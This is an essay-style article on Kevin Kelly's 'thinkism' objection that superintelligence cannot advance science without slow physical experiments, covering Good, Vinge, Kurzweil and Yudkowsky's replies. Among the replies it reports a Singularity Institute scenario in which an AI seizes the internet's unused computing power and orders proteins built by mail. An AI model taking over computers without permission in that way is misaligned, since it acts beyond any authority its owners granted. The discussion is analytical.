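# Thinkism: the objection that intelligence cannot produce progress without experiments

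## The idea of the Singularity and what Kelly was answering

Thinkism is the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem just by thinking about it. The American technology writer Kevin Kelly named the belief in September 2008 because he thought it lay behind a set of forecasts about artificial intelligence. The forecasters expected a machine smarter than any person to cure diseases, end ageing and invent whole new technologies, perhaps within days of its arrival. Kelly thought this was impossible because such problems need slow physical experiments as well as thought. AI systems now do scientific work of their own, so parts of the disagreement can be checked against results that didn't exist in 2008.

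### The intelligence explosion

The forecasts go back to Irving John Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design an even better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that it would be the last invention people needed to make. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and judged that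 Good had captured the essence of this runaway process.

In an earlier version of the idea, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good also claimed that after the explosion "all the problems of science and technology will be handed over to machines". The argument about machine design does not establish this further claim. A machine might be superb at designing its successors, if that work goes on inside a computer, and still have to wait three weeks for a dish of cells to grow.

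Good's argument also doesn't settle how fast the explosion would run. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) took up this question in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a short paper for newcomers from the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded and that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They described two opposed pressures. Each improvement makes an AI better at finding further improvements, but the easiest ones are found first, so later ones are harder to find. On balance, they expected a high rate of improvement. They argued that software was holding AI back more than hardware, so by the time someone wrote the right software, there might be a glut of computers on which to run many fast copies of it. They also saw no reason to think that human intelligence was near any ceiling. They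 did not list waiting for experimental results among the pressures. The omission may mean little in such a short paper, but Kelly had complained of the same omission two years earlier.

### The Singularity

Vinge gave the idea its popular name, though the mathematician John von Neumann had used the word in conversation in the 1950s. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind. In a paper he presented at a NASA symposium in March 1993, Vinge described the Singularity as the point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and said it would be caused by greater-than-human intelligence. He said he would be surprised if this came before 2005 or after 2030.

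Vinge expected progress to be fast because of a comparison with evolution. Natural selection tests each variation in the world itself, by whether animals live or die with it. People can instead simulate outcomes in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running these simulations faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between people and animals. Developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would then probably come within a century.

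The comparison is a good one, but it takes the thinker's knowledge of the world for granted. A what-if in the head is only as good as that knowledge, and running it faster adds nothing to it. Vinge came close to this point when he distinguished weak superhumanity, a mind like ours running faster, from strong superhumanity, a better kind of mind. He doubted that speed alone would produce the strong kind, since a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years might never arrive at one human insight. He thought most speculation about superhuman minds rested on the weak kind. The difference matters here because a faster mind gets more thinking into each day, whereas a better one might also learn more from each observation.

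In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a wide readership and placed the Singularity at around 2045. He meant a merger of people with machines, in which tiny devices would link the brain to computers and expand human intelligence millions of times over. His evidence was a long trend that he named the law of accelerating returns, in which information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. Nineteen years later, in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation, and declared the forecast on schedule. This trend in the price of computing bears on how much thinking machines will do, but much less directly on the speed of biological processes such as aging in mice.

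Kurzweil had a personal stake in the date. He was born in February 1948 and would turn 97 in 2045. Kelly (2008), in *Thinkism*, described him as taking 250 pills a day to live that long, on the theory that whoever reaches the Singularity will live forever, because a superintelligence (an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) would cure cancer, heart disease and death itself soon after it appeared. In Kurzweil's 2024 book, however, biotechnology defeats ageing before the enlargement of the brain and the Singularity. He expects human-level AI by 2029, so machines would be helping, but this order leaves biologists less time.

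By then writers were using "intelligence explosion" and "Singularity" almost interchangeably. Yudkowsky and colleagues treated "Singularity" as a later name for Good's explosion. Elsewhere, Yudkowsky complained that the word had picked up unwelcome associations, and said the kind of Singularity he meant had little to do with Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors. It helps to distinguish the two terms. An intelligence explosion is a process in which an AI improves AI, the improved AI does so faster, and so on. The Singularity is a predicted period in which machines smarter than people drive technical progress too fast for people to foresee its results. Kelly argues, roughly, that very intelligent machines would still have to wait for slow experiments, in which case an intelligence explosion could happen without a Singularity.

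### The scenario of the email and the courier

Kelly was responding in particular to "Why Work Toward the Singularity", an essay from the Singularity Institute. In the scenario he quotes, a smarter-than-human AI takes over all the unused computing power on the internet within hours. In a few more hours it solves the protein folding problem for artificial proteins. It then emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories that make short protein chains, and a courier delivers the products two days later. Someone mixes them, and they assemble themselves into a molecule-sized device that responds to sound and can build more advanced nanotechnology, meaning machinery made with control over individual molecules.

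A protein is a chain of small molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a shape, and this shape largely determines what the protein does in the body. The folding problem is to predict the shape from the order of the amino acids. Designing an artificial protein means working in reverse, from a useful shape to a chain that will fold into it. Researchers already had medical reasons to study folding. Stanford Magazine's *Strength in Numbers* described how the chemist Vijay Pande enlisted thousands of volunteers' home computers to simulate it, hoping to help with Alzheimer's and mad cow disease. He used home computers because the average PC left about 99 percent of its processing power unused over a day. The scenario's opening therefore had a modest real counterpart, though in Pande's project the owners had agreed to the use of their computers.

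Kelly objected to the scenario's timetable. It allows less than a day for thinking, two more days for manufacture and delivery, and no time for anything else. Nobody measures whether the proteins folded as predicted, and there is no time to reorder if the first order fails.

The institute gave a general argument for this kind of confidence in a passage of the essay reprinted in *Singularity Summit 09* (2009), a post on the technology-policy blog Technology Liberation Front. It argued that nobody can put an upper limit on what a superintelligence could do, because any proposed limit might have a workaround that people are not clever enough to see. But people can set a lower limit, because if they can see how more or faster human thinking would solve a problem, then a smarter-than-human mind can probably solve it too, perhaps by a quite different method. In that light, the email and the courier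 look like an illustration of the least one should expect rather than a detailed forecast.

The argument is hard to fault as a conditional, but it covers only problems where what was missing was thought, and the institute was too quick to count problems as being of this kind. Kelly picked out the essay's remark that even humans could probably overcome certain difficulties "given hundreds of years to think about it", and he named the assumption behind it thinkism. The remark would have been much more plausible if it had allowed hundreds of years for testing as well as thinking.

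### What Kelly accepted

Kelly was sympathetic to technology. He was the founding executive editor of *Wired*, a magazine that covered the early internet more enthusiastically than most. The website Edge, in its introduction to his *The Technium and the 7th Kingdom of Life* (2007), gave his title at *Wired* as Senior Maverick. He published his essay on thinkism on his own site on 29 September 2008.

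In the 2008 essay, Kelly granted his opponents a great deal. He wrote that nothing in the make-up of the universe or of the human mind seemed to rule out a machine as smart as a person, and that probably nothing ruled out a smarter one, though he was less sure of that. He thought it very possible that a smarter one would emerge by 2045 or long before, and he bet that Google would build it. He expected it to speed science up, but he denied that much would change the day after it emerged. This makes his objection unusual, because most criticisms of the Singularity attack the premise that such machines are possible or near. Kelly moved towards that kind of criticism in a later essay, which listed five assumptions behind the expectation that superhuman intelligence will arise soon and found no evidence for any of them. The 2008 argument does not depend on this later doubt.

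### Five terms

Five ordinary words are central to what follows from Kelly's objection, and a vegetable garden supplies an example of each. An observation is a record of something that happened without the observer arranging it, such as a gardener's note that the tomatoes beside the south wall ripen first. A hypothesis is a proposed explanation that could turn out to be false, such as that those tomatoes ripen first because of the wall's warmth and not because of the soil there. In an experiment, the investigator changes one thing on purpose and watches the result. For example, the gardener fills two pots with the same soil, puts one by the wall and the other in the open, and compares them.

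A simulation is a calculation that imitates a process, such as a gardening program that uses the temperature to predict when tomatoes will ripen. The program can run through a thousand summers in a second, but someone has to check its predictions against real tomatoes before trusting them. The computer scientist Michael Littman said in *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI* that anything short of the real world is "excellent for proposing possible solutions but not sufficient to evaluate them".

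Kelly uses the term "calendar time" for the time an experiment takes because the process under study takes that long, however fast the experimenter thinks. A tomato plant needs about two months to go from planting out to ripe fruit. Vinge imagined a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers. A gardener with such a mind would have the equivalent of more than 160,000 years to think before the first tomato ripened, but would have results from only one summer by then.

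### Three questions in one

People who argue about thinkism are often answering different questions. One is how much a reasoner can infer from existing data. Mathematics is the extreme case, since a proof needs no measurements. The folding step in the institute's scenario assumes that known physics and known proteins are enough to predict how proteins fold. That was a reasonable bet, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted the shapes of most natural proteins by learning from structures that biologists had already measured. But Kelly held that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions by reading everything scientists have published about it.

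How fast investigators can get new data depends on instruments, money and how many experiments can run at once, as well as on calendar time. These do not all change at the same rate. By Kurzweil's figures, the cost of reading a person's genome fell by about 99.997 percent between his 2005 book and his 2024 one. Over the same years, nobody found a way to watch a human being age by a decade in less than a decade. Running more experiments at once produces more results in a given period, but it does not shorten the wait for a process that takes a fixed time.

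The third question is how fast a finding changes the world. A new algorithm can be running on millions of machines the same day, but a new drug needs a regulator's approval, a factory and doctors willing to prescribe it, even though none of these steps adds evidence about whether the drug works. Kelly was answering this question when he predicted that "not much" would happen on the day after a superhuman AI appeared, although most of his reasons concern the other two.

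Treating the three questions as one hides where people disagree. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would deduce nearly everything from existing data could still expect slow change because factories and regulators are slow. That person shares Kelly's conclusion but rejects his main premise. Others could accept his premise that new data are indispensable, but expect robots to collect them so quickly that his conclusion is wrong. Kurzweil's hope of outliving ageing is more vulnerable than either position because it needs a good answer to all three questions by about 2045. Someone has to find a treatment, show that it works in people, and get it to Kurzweil, who would by then be in his nineties.

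## Kevin Kelly's argument that thinking is not enough

Kelly made his case in about a thousand words and did not set it out formally. Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. Scientists have not yet recorded enough data to reveal how ageing works, how to cure cancer or how to build a working fusion reactor, however intelligent the reader of those data may be.
2. Only experiments in the physical world can supply the missing data.
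3. Many of these experiments, especially those on living things, take calendar time: days at least, and often months or years.
4. An AI that only thinks therefore has no results. To get results it must act in the world by running experiments, building prototypes and failing.
5. So not much would happen on the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared.
6. So readers need not worry about the Singularity in their lifetimes.

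Kelly said his opponents' mistake was "a confusion between intelligence and work". He set aside their motives, including what he called the Maes-Garreau effect, the habit of predicting that a technological rescue will arrive just before one's own death. For medicine, most of his argument that a superintelligent AI would change little on its first day is persuasive, but it does not follow that little would change over a lifetime.

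### What existing data can settle

The example of the gardener from the previous section shows why thought alone sometimes fails. Suppose the bed beside the south wall has richer soil as well as more warmth, and the notebook records that the plants there ripened first in each of twenty summers. Warmth and soil could each explain this record. A genius reading the notebook could choose between them no better than anyone else, because both explanations predict the same entries. The experiment with the two pots would settle the question in one summer.

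Kelly thought biologists were in the same position, without enough "proper data" to come close to solving death. He may be right, but he asserted this more than he argued for it, and it is hard to know because it is a claim about every possible reader of the literature. That human readers haven't found a cure there is only weak evidence about what a far better reader would find.

Kelly said almost nothing specific about cancer. He was more definite about ageing, writing that no amount of thinkism would discover how a cell ages "or how telomeres fall off". Telomeres are the protective ends of chromosomes, and they get shorter as cells divide. The example is awkward for his argument because the Soviet biologist Alexey Olovnikov worked out by reasoning, in the early 1970s, that chromosome ends ought to shorten with each division. Olovnikov started from what biologists knew about how cells copy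 DNA, and from Leonard Hayflick's discovery that human cells in a dish divide only a limited number of times. Experimenters did not measure the shortening in ageing human cells until around 1990.

So a thinker got the right hypothesis from data that other people had collected for other purposes, and biologists then took nearly two decades to confirm it. This case is still consistent with a weaker version of Kelly's premise, that the literature may hold enough to suggest an answer but often not enough to distinguish it from equally plausible wrong ones. The weaker version is enough for his argument against instant cures, since a doctor can do little with a list of ten plausible theories.

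Kelly has also acknowledged that a learner can manage with much less data than today's AI uses. In a podcast interview with Tim Ferriss (2023), he pointed out that a toddler can learn the difference between a cat and a dog from about a dozen examples, whereas the AI models of the time needed billions. He called toddlers an existence proof that it is possible to learn more from each observation. The comparison slightly understates the toddler's data, since the toddler has already spent a year or two looking at the world. Still, if AIs can improve in this way, the amount of new data a problem requires depends partly on the learner.

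### Waiting for nature and waiting for equipment

Kelly's physics examples involve a different kind of delay from his cell examples. He wrote that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would "know nothing new" without a collider, a machine that smashes particles together so that physicists can study what comes out. Engineers had first sent protons around the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva nineteen days before he published. An electrical fault stopped the machine nine days after that first run, and it stayed off for more than a year.

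Theorists including Peter Higgs predicted a new particle in 1964, and physicists detected it at the collider in 2012. This supports Kelly, because until then they had a good prediction but no way of knowing whether it was true. But the 48-year wait was for people to work out where to look, then design, fund and build a machine powerful enough to look there. The particle itself breaks up almost instantly, so the delay did not come from a slow natural process. Better designs or more money could have shortened the work, but they would not make a cell divide sooner.

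The fusion example has a similar problem. Kelly wrote that no AI could think about all past fission experiments and "come up with working nuclear fusion in a day". Fission splits heavy atoms and fusion joins light ones, so he gave his imaginary AI mostly the wrong data. A fairer test would let it study the decades of experiments on fusion. The words "in a day" also make the claim trivially true, since even an engineer with a perfect design could not build a reactor that fast. The example therefore doesn't show whether the AI would be held back by a lack of knowledge or by the time it takes to build a reactor.

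His point about simulation is much better. Kelly expected that people would one day simulate a whole cell on a computer and run the simulation far faster than a real cell. But they would have to test it against real cells, so checking a prediction of what a cell will do over the next month would take a month. A commenter on Kelly's repost of the essay objected that economists, biologists and astrophysicists already use "digital twins", detailed computer models of real systems, and that experimenting on such a model is itself a form of thinking. The commenter conceded that the models won't cover everything.

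Both of them have a point, and they disagree less than they seem to. Once scientists have found that a model reliably predicts a certain kind of behaviour, they can use it to answer thousands of questions of that kind without waiting to repeat the whole check for each one. They can also test a model against the past, as weather forecasters do when they run a new program on old weather data, so they don't have to wait for new events. This doesn't work for anything truly new. Hospitals have no records of patients taking a drug that has just been invented, so a model's predictions about that drug can't be checked until someone takes it.

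### How far the conclusions reach

Kelly wrote that to be useful an AI has "to be embodied in the world". If he meant a robot body, the claim is too strong, since an AI can act by sending instructions to people. The AI in the Singularity Institute's scenario does this when it orders proteins by email. So the institute wasn't relying on thought alone, and its view is closer to Kelly's than the word "thinkism" suggests. They disagreed about how many rounds of action and failure an invention takes. The institute assumed one round and no failures, which is very hard to believe for a new kind of machine.

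Kelly's prediction of "not much" on the day after the AI appears follows from his point about experiments. If a cure depends on even one experiment that lasts longer than a day, nobody will have it tomorrow. But he also ruled out instant discoveries in "the minute, hour, day or year" afterward. His claim about the year doesn't follow, because he allowed that some experiments take only days, and many of those would fit in a year.

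The wait for a solution depends on how many experiments have to follow one another and how long each one lasts. A hundred experiments in a row take 300 days if each lasts three days, but 300 years if each lasts three years because the investigators have to watch mice grow old. Kelly's premises are compatible with both. He predicted "many generations of experiments" before anyone achieves immortality, but he never estimated how many, or how many could run side by side. Michael Anissimov, who answered him in the blog post *Think Twice*, expected superintelligence to matter much more than Kelly thought it would.

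Without such an estimate, Kelly could not justify saying "in your lifetime". A reader who was 30 in 2008 could reasonably expect to live into the 2050s. Kelly thought a smarter-than-human AI might well appear by 2045 or long before, so this reader could live through ten or twenty years of AI-assisted experiments. That is enough time for several consecutive human trials and many more experiments on cells. It may not be enough to cure ageing, but nothing in the essay rules out a cure in that time. Kelly's reasons also count against what he called an "instant Singularity", but his opening sentence dismissed the Singularity altogether.

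Kelly also took all his examples from biology and physics. Mathematicians can prove theorems without physical experiments, and programmers can often test new programs in seconds. His conclusion that an AI "cannot think its way to solving the world's problems" is too broad because it doesn't account for such work. His argument also leaves open whether an AI could improve AI quickly, which is the step that most of the forecasts he was answering depend on.

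Near the end of the essay, Kelly told his readers that they could relax. Slow medical progress is a poor reason to relax about AI in general. An AI would not need to understand ageing to break into a bank's computers or help someone make a known poison, because the knowledge for both already exists. But the 2008 essay is not about dangerous machines. Kelly seems to have been addressing the worry that the world would change beyond recognition overnight, and the essay is a much stronger answer to that worry.

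Kelly's concessions also make a long delay less certain. He had no doubt that AI would accelerate science, as ordinary computers already had, and he hoped the acceleration would be significant. He thought a super AI would "ask questions no human would ask". Good questions save time, because an investigator who thinks of the decisive experiment first can skip many less informative ones. He did not rule out that people would eventually become immortal, but he thought it would take a long series of experiments. If AI cut fifty years of medical research to ten, Kelly would have been right that the results would not arrive on the first day, but many of his opponents would still feel that they had been right about the Singularity.

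Critics quoted in *Existential risk from AI* made a similar argument, describing progress in neuroscience, fusion and cancer research as rare flashes of insight amid "slow grind-it-out lab work". The philosopher David Thorstad applied a related idea to AI development. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper "Against the singularity hypothesis", progress in AI relies on search, computation, storage and much else, and any one of these could hold back overall progress if it proves hard to speed up.

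### What Kelly kept and what he changed

Kelly has since corrected a few spelling and grammar errors in the essay without changing its argument, and he has reposted it on Substack. He explained in *Over the long term, the future is decided by optimists* (2026) that he sometimes reposts older essays there, so the repost is only mild evidence that he still agrees with every line, and his newer writing is a better guide to his current views.

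Kelly's largest retreat from what he had granted in 2008 came in "The Myth of a Superhuman AI", the 2017 *Wired* essay that listed the five assumptions. He came to doubt that "smarter than people" describes a single thing. In *Artificial Intelligences, So Far*, a memo he wrote in November 2024 and posted on his blog, The Technium, in 2025, he described intelligence as having many dimensions, with no single scale on which machines could pass us. AIs could go beyond humans as whales do, by being different. This change has little effect on the argument about experiments, because an AI that was better than people at designing drugs and worse at everything else would still have to wait for the trials.

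In the same memo, Kelly wrote that abstract reasoning was a superpower, but he still thought the ability "to get things done" in the physical world was far more powerful. He also gave two reasons for delay that he had barely mentioned in 2008. First, companies have to reorganise around AI, as they once did around electric motors and telephones. He estimated that they and everyone else would need five to ten years to absorb the AI of 2024, even if it never improved. Second, he claimed that machine intelligence was rising very slowly, because each modest gain in reasoning took exponentially more data and computing power. This second claim was about the systems of 2024, and it has held up less well than his argument about experiments, which does not depend on it.

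Kelly also began to apply the word "thinkism" to AI itself. He told Ferriss that none of the inventors of chatbots had any idea how people would be using them, and that people discover what a technology can do, and eventually what harm it causes, by using it. He concluded that banning AI would be a mistake, because nobody can steer a technology that nobody is using. This reasoning is sensible for small, reversible harms, but much less comforting for irreversible ones, because people would discover them too late.

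Kelly seemed to recognise the difficulty elsewhere in the interview, when he praised the small group who track asteroids and the recent mission that had knocked one off course. Nobody proposes letting an asteroid hit Earth to learn about impacts. The mission was an experiment, so it fits his objection to relying on thought alone, but people ran it on a harmless asteroid before they needed to deflect a dangerous one. The same approach to AI would mean testing dangerous abilities under controlled conditions before release, which is rather different from learning about them through general use.

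Kelly's view that the Singularity is always about to happen has barely changed. In 2008 he predicted that it would keep receding until people looked back and realised it had already happened, with benefits quite different from those they had expected. In *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, Nils Gilman (2026) reported a conversation in which Kelly gave language as an earlier example of such a change, since no early human could have announced that talking was about to reorganise society. Kelly added that every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment just before take-off.

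This is a good explanation of why the forecasts always sound urgent, but it is hard to reconcile with the reassurance at the start of the 2008 essay. If people can recognise a singularity only afterwards, a reader who sees no sign of one has little reason to think it is far away. Kelly also told Gilman that it seemed "kind of silly" to expect AI either to make everyone immortal or to kill everyone, with nothing in between. He expects gradual, uneven improvement that creates new problems. That may well be the most likely outcome, but the extreme forecasts' resemblance to religious prophecy is not evidence of how likely they are.

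By August 2026, Kelly had given AI a new role in his account of science. The superhuman AI of his 2008 essay was like a brilliant physicist without a collider, but *Without a theory of intelligence* (Kelly, 2026) compared AI to the collider. Kelly argued that progress comes from new instruments, as germ theory came from the microscope, and that AI would be the instrument for studying minds. Scientists could take artificial minds apart and run endless experiments on them that nobody could or would run on a person. Kelly still believed that people learn by building and testing.

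Kelly did not remark on it, but experiments on an artificial mind can be faster than experiments on living tissue, because the mind runs on a computer and the experimenter does not have to wait for a cell's metabolism. He bet that building a thousand AIs, guided by a real theory of intelligence, would teach people more about their own brains than a century of neuroscience has. If he is right, experiments on AIs could replace some slow biological experiments, although by his own earlier reasoning about simulations, someone would still have to check the results against living brains.

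Kelly had also become less relaxed about AI. He wrote that people can never predict what AI will do without a theory of intelligence, and called this a problem. He thought such a theory might be necessary for building good values into AI, which engineers were attempting by "unscientific trial and error".

Kelly compared AI development to that of the early steam engine, which engineers improved through decades of expensive tinkering before they understood that its power comes from a difference in temperature. That understanding showed them which hardware problems were worth solving. Kelly hoped that a theory of intelligence would likewise let engineers judge an approach to AI before spending $100 million on training a model, and perhaps tell them how smart anything can get. In 2008 he had said that thinking might be only a small part of science, but a little more thinking early on would have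 saved steam engineers years of experiments. Kelly still expects the theory of intelligence to come from patient building and a lot of foolish ideas.

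## The reply that existing data hold far more than people have extracted

Kelly's first premise was that existing data are not enough, however intelligent the reader. Yudkowsky had defended nearly the opposite view four months earlier, on 22 May 2008, in *That Alien Message*, a short story with a moral. He thought even Einstein had extracted only a tiny part of the information in his observations. Yudkowsky's argument is the most direct challenge to Kelly's premise, and people who reject the experiment objection still rely on it.

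### A few frames from another universe

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and potential Einsteins are a thousand times more common than on ours. One night, stars across the galaxy begin to change in brightness, one each second, always by a factor of exactly 256. People record each brightening or dimming as one bit. The changes stop after 4,194,304 bits, or about seven weeks.

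The analysts soon notice that the pattern nearly repeats from the 16,385th bit, so they lay the message out as a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows, with 32 bits in each cell. After years of work, two theories survive. In one, the grid is a flat picture of objects in five-dimensional space. In the other, it is a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change from step to step by fixed rules. To check that they aren't fooling themselves, the scientists show bright students only the first 32 rows and see how well the students' theories predict the other 224.

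A second grid arrives ten years later. It fits small movements of objects in the five-dimensional space and looks nothing like the next step of any leading automaton. A third grid, after another ten years, shows how the movements speed up and slow down, and the physicists have to heavily revise their theory. By the fifth grid, they predict almost everything they see. Humanity gains power over the aliens' world at the end of the story, but it still needs the aliens' published experiments and somebody to carry out physical steps on its behalf.

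The story makes it easy to believe that a small record can contain a great deal of physics, but one detail favours Kelly. A planet full of geniuses spent ten years on the first grid without being able to choose between the two theories, and the first 128 bits of the second grid, about two minutes of starlight, were enough to decide. The geniuses could also draw on thousands of years of their own mathematics and experiments. An AI with access to the scientific literature would have that advantage too, but it would come from experiments that people had already done.

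### How much one bit can settle

Yudkowsky accepted that there is a limit to what anyone can deduce from a finite amount of data. He said that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. To see why, suppose an observer is about to learn the answer to a yes-or-no question, and the hypotheses that predict "yes" have a combined probability of *p*. The answer is yes with probability *p*, which eliminates the other hypotheses and their 1 − *p*, or no with probability 1 − *p*, which eliminates *p*. The expected amount eliminated is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of one half when *p* is one half.

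An observer who always finds a question that splits the remaining hypotheses evenly can therefore narrow a billion equally likely hypotheses to one in about 30 answers, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. An observer whose answers each eliminate only 1 percent of the remaining hypotheses needs about 2,060. If each answer takes a week, the first observer finishes in about seven months and the second in about forty years. This is a strong point for Yudkowsky, since both observers have the same equipment and wait equally long for each result.

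But the 30 bits have to be well chosen. The gardener's twenty summers of notes contained none that could distinguish the effect of warmth from that of soil, because both explanations predicted every entry. Yudkowsky himself noted that a redundant message conveys no more than its compressed version, and that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. The size of a record is therefore a poor guide to how many questions we can answer with it.

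In some systems, old measurements also lose their value. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, by the research group AI Impacts, discusses chaotic systems, in which uncertainty grows exponentially with time. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, forecasting ten days further ahead requires initial measurements about a thousand times more precise, and better reasoning can't supply that precision.

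### The ideal reasoner

Yudkowsky's standard for perfect use of data was Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. The method considers every computer program that could print a stream of observations. Each program starts with a weight that halves with every extra bit of its length, so simpler explanations count for more. After each observation, the method discards the programs that would have printed something else and uses the weights of the rest to predict what comes next. If some program correctly describes the world, the method's total expected error stays below a limit however long it runs, and that limit is lower when the program is shorter.

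Nobody can carry out the procedure, because there are infinitely many programs to try and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. Yudkowsky called it "only a formalism" and asked readers to imagine infinite computing power. He used it to show how far above human performance the limit might be. He compared people who take comfort in the existence of a limit to someone who hopes a flame-retardant suit will protect them from a supernova because a supernova's power is finite.

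He was right that the limit is very high, but this is only weak evidence about how close a real machine could get to it. The ideal reasoner also has a weakness that matters for Kelly's argument. If two programs would have printed the same observations so far, the reasoner keeps both and favours the shorter one. If the longer program is the true one, then even with infinite computing power the reasoner will favour the wrong explanation until a new observation distinguishes them.

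### The falling apple

In the most disputed passage of the piece, Yudkowsky claimed that a Bayesian superintelligence connected to a webcam would invent general relativity as a hypothesis "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple". A Bayesian superintelligence uses the rules of probability to revise its confidence in each hypothesis as evidence arrives. General relativity is Einstein's theory that gravity is a curving of space and time. It replaced Newton's theory, in which masses pull on each other. Yudkowsky allowed that the superintelligence might still rank Newton's theory higher.

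In April 2023 a computational physicist published a detailed rebuttal, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, on the forum LessWrong. The physicist took Yudkowsky to mean that a picture of an apple and another of some grass would make general relativity fairly likely. Yudkowsky's actual claim was weaker, but most of the objections apply to it too.

The physicist granted that the first few pictures would be very informative. One picture would rule out a vast number of possible worlds, a second might suggest solid objects in three dimensions, and a third would introduce the idea of acceleration. After that, each new picture quickly adds less, and frame 2,001 of a falling apple contains hardly anything that was not in the first 2,000. But three frames give only three positions, which are enough to calculate two average speeds and one acceleration but not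 to check whether the acceleration is constant.

A bigger difficulty is that the video fits too many theories. Newton held that all masses attract each other, but the attraction between two apples falling side by side is too weak to see, so the video can look like evidence against him. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton, enough to move each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (The physicist's figure for the distance is about ten times too small, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. When Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in 1798, he needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate hanging balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

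Someone who had seen only the video could instead suppose that the ground pulls equally on everything, or that the camera is inside an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object, the Earth, more than 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple. Choosing Einstein's theory over Newton's is even harder. The classic evidence was a drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds a century, about a hundredth of a degree, and the slight bending of starlight as it passes the sun. The physicist ended the post by revealing that its pictures of the apple and the grass were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither theory of gravity.

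The best reply in the comments was that the video doesn't favour Newton either. The two theories make almost identical predictions about apples, so the choice between them depends on which is simpler. The physicist thought Newton's was obviously simpler because it would be easier to program into a simulation. The commenter answered that this confuses a simple law with one that is quick to compute. Einstein's field equations fit on one line, though they can be very hard to solve, and they might seem natural to a mind as familiar with curved geometry as people are with flat geometry. The physicist conceded that general relativity may well be the simplest theory for someone who knows what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, but not for someone who has only three frames. The commenter wasn't trying to defend the three-frame claim and allowed that it might be an overstatement.

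Another commenter pointed out that a complete explanation of a video must describe the camera, the planet and the apple as well as the laws of physics, and that describing these objects takes far more information than describing the laws. A reasoner looking for the shortest total description might therefore settle on strange laws that make the rest easier to describe.

Yudkowsky's claim is still more defensible than it first appears. The physicist's alternative to gravity, an accelerating spaceship, is close to the idea Einstein started from in 1907, that a person in a closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration. A mind with enough time might follow the same route and include general relativity in a very long list of candidate theories. But if several candidates predict the same video, studying it longer cannot show which of them is right.

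*Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down*, a short answer to Kelly's kind of objection, argues that confirming a hypothesis often takes little more information than noticing it. The arithmetic supports this. Singling out one hypothesis from a billion takes about 30 bits, and raising it from even odds to a thousand to one takes only ten more. But some bits are much harder to get than others. The ten bits that favoured Einstein over Newton came from telescopes, and a webcam pointed at apples would never have supplied them.

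### Evidence that was waiting for a theory

Some of those bits were already in the astronomers' records, which makes Mercury a much better example for Yudkowsky than the apple. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit drifted more than Newton's theory predicted, and some had searched for an undiscovered planet that would explain it. In 1915 Einstein calculated that his new theory gave the right drift, without needing any new observations.

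Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discuss the case in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book also uses Einstein as an example of how much a person can deduce from limited observations. In the supplement, they argue that waiting for the 1919 eclipse, when astronomers photographed the bending of starlight, did not delay any real progress, because careful thinkers could already see that general relativity was right. In their view, the rule that only new observations count is a crutch for people prone to hindsight and cheating.

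Yudkowsky and Soares give the wait as eight years, but Einstein completed general relativity in November 1915, less than four years before the eclipse. Eight years fits only if one counts from 1911, when he published a prediction of the bending that was half the correct size. He corrected it by developing the theory, without any measurement of starlight to guide him. That correction illustrates the power of thought better than the example they chose.

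Their point about old evidence is sound for general relativity, because the theory had no adjustable number that Einstein could have tuned to match Mercury's orbit. A theory of ageing might have dozens of adjustable numbers, so its author could make it fit almost any existing data. Patient records may also not show which of two linked changes causes the other. In such cases, new observations do more than make up for weak reasoning.

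Yudkowsky and Soares concede part of the experiment objection, writing that even a civilisation of incredibly intelligent reasoners "must occasionally wait for experimental results to come back". But they think better reasoning will often make a test unnecessary because earlier observations already contain the answer, and that where a test is necessary, a clever reasoner can often find a quicker one. They do not estimate how often. As an example of avoiding a test, they say that AIs can sometimes learn to pilot robots entirely in simulation. This works because people already know how solid objects move, but nobody can yet simulate a human body well enough to test a drug that way.

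### The seeds and the ciphers

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems answered several old questions from records that had been available for decades or centuries. One was about elliptic curves, the equations behind many of the digital signatures that secure websites. *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes the background. In 2000, the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of curves, each with a "seed", an arbitrary-looking number that fixes part of the equation. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected it had chosen them to produce curves it could secretly break. The best available story was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had generated them from a joke sentence like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

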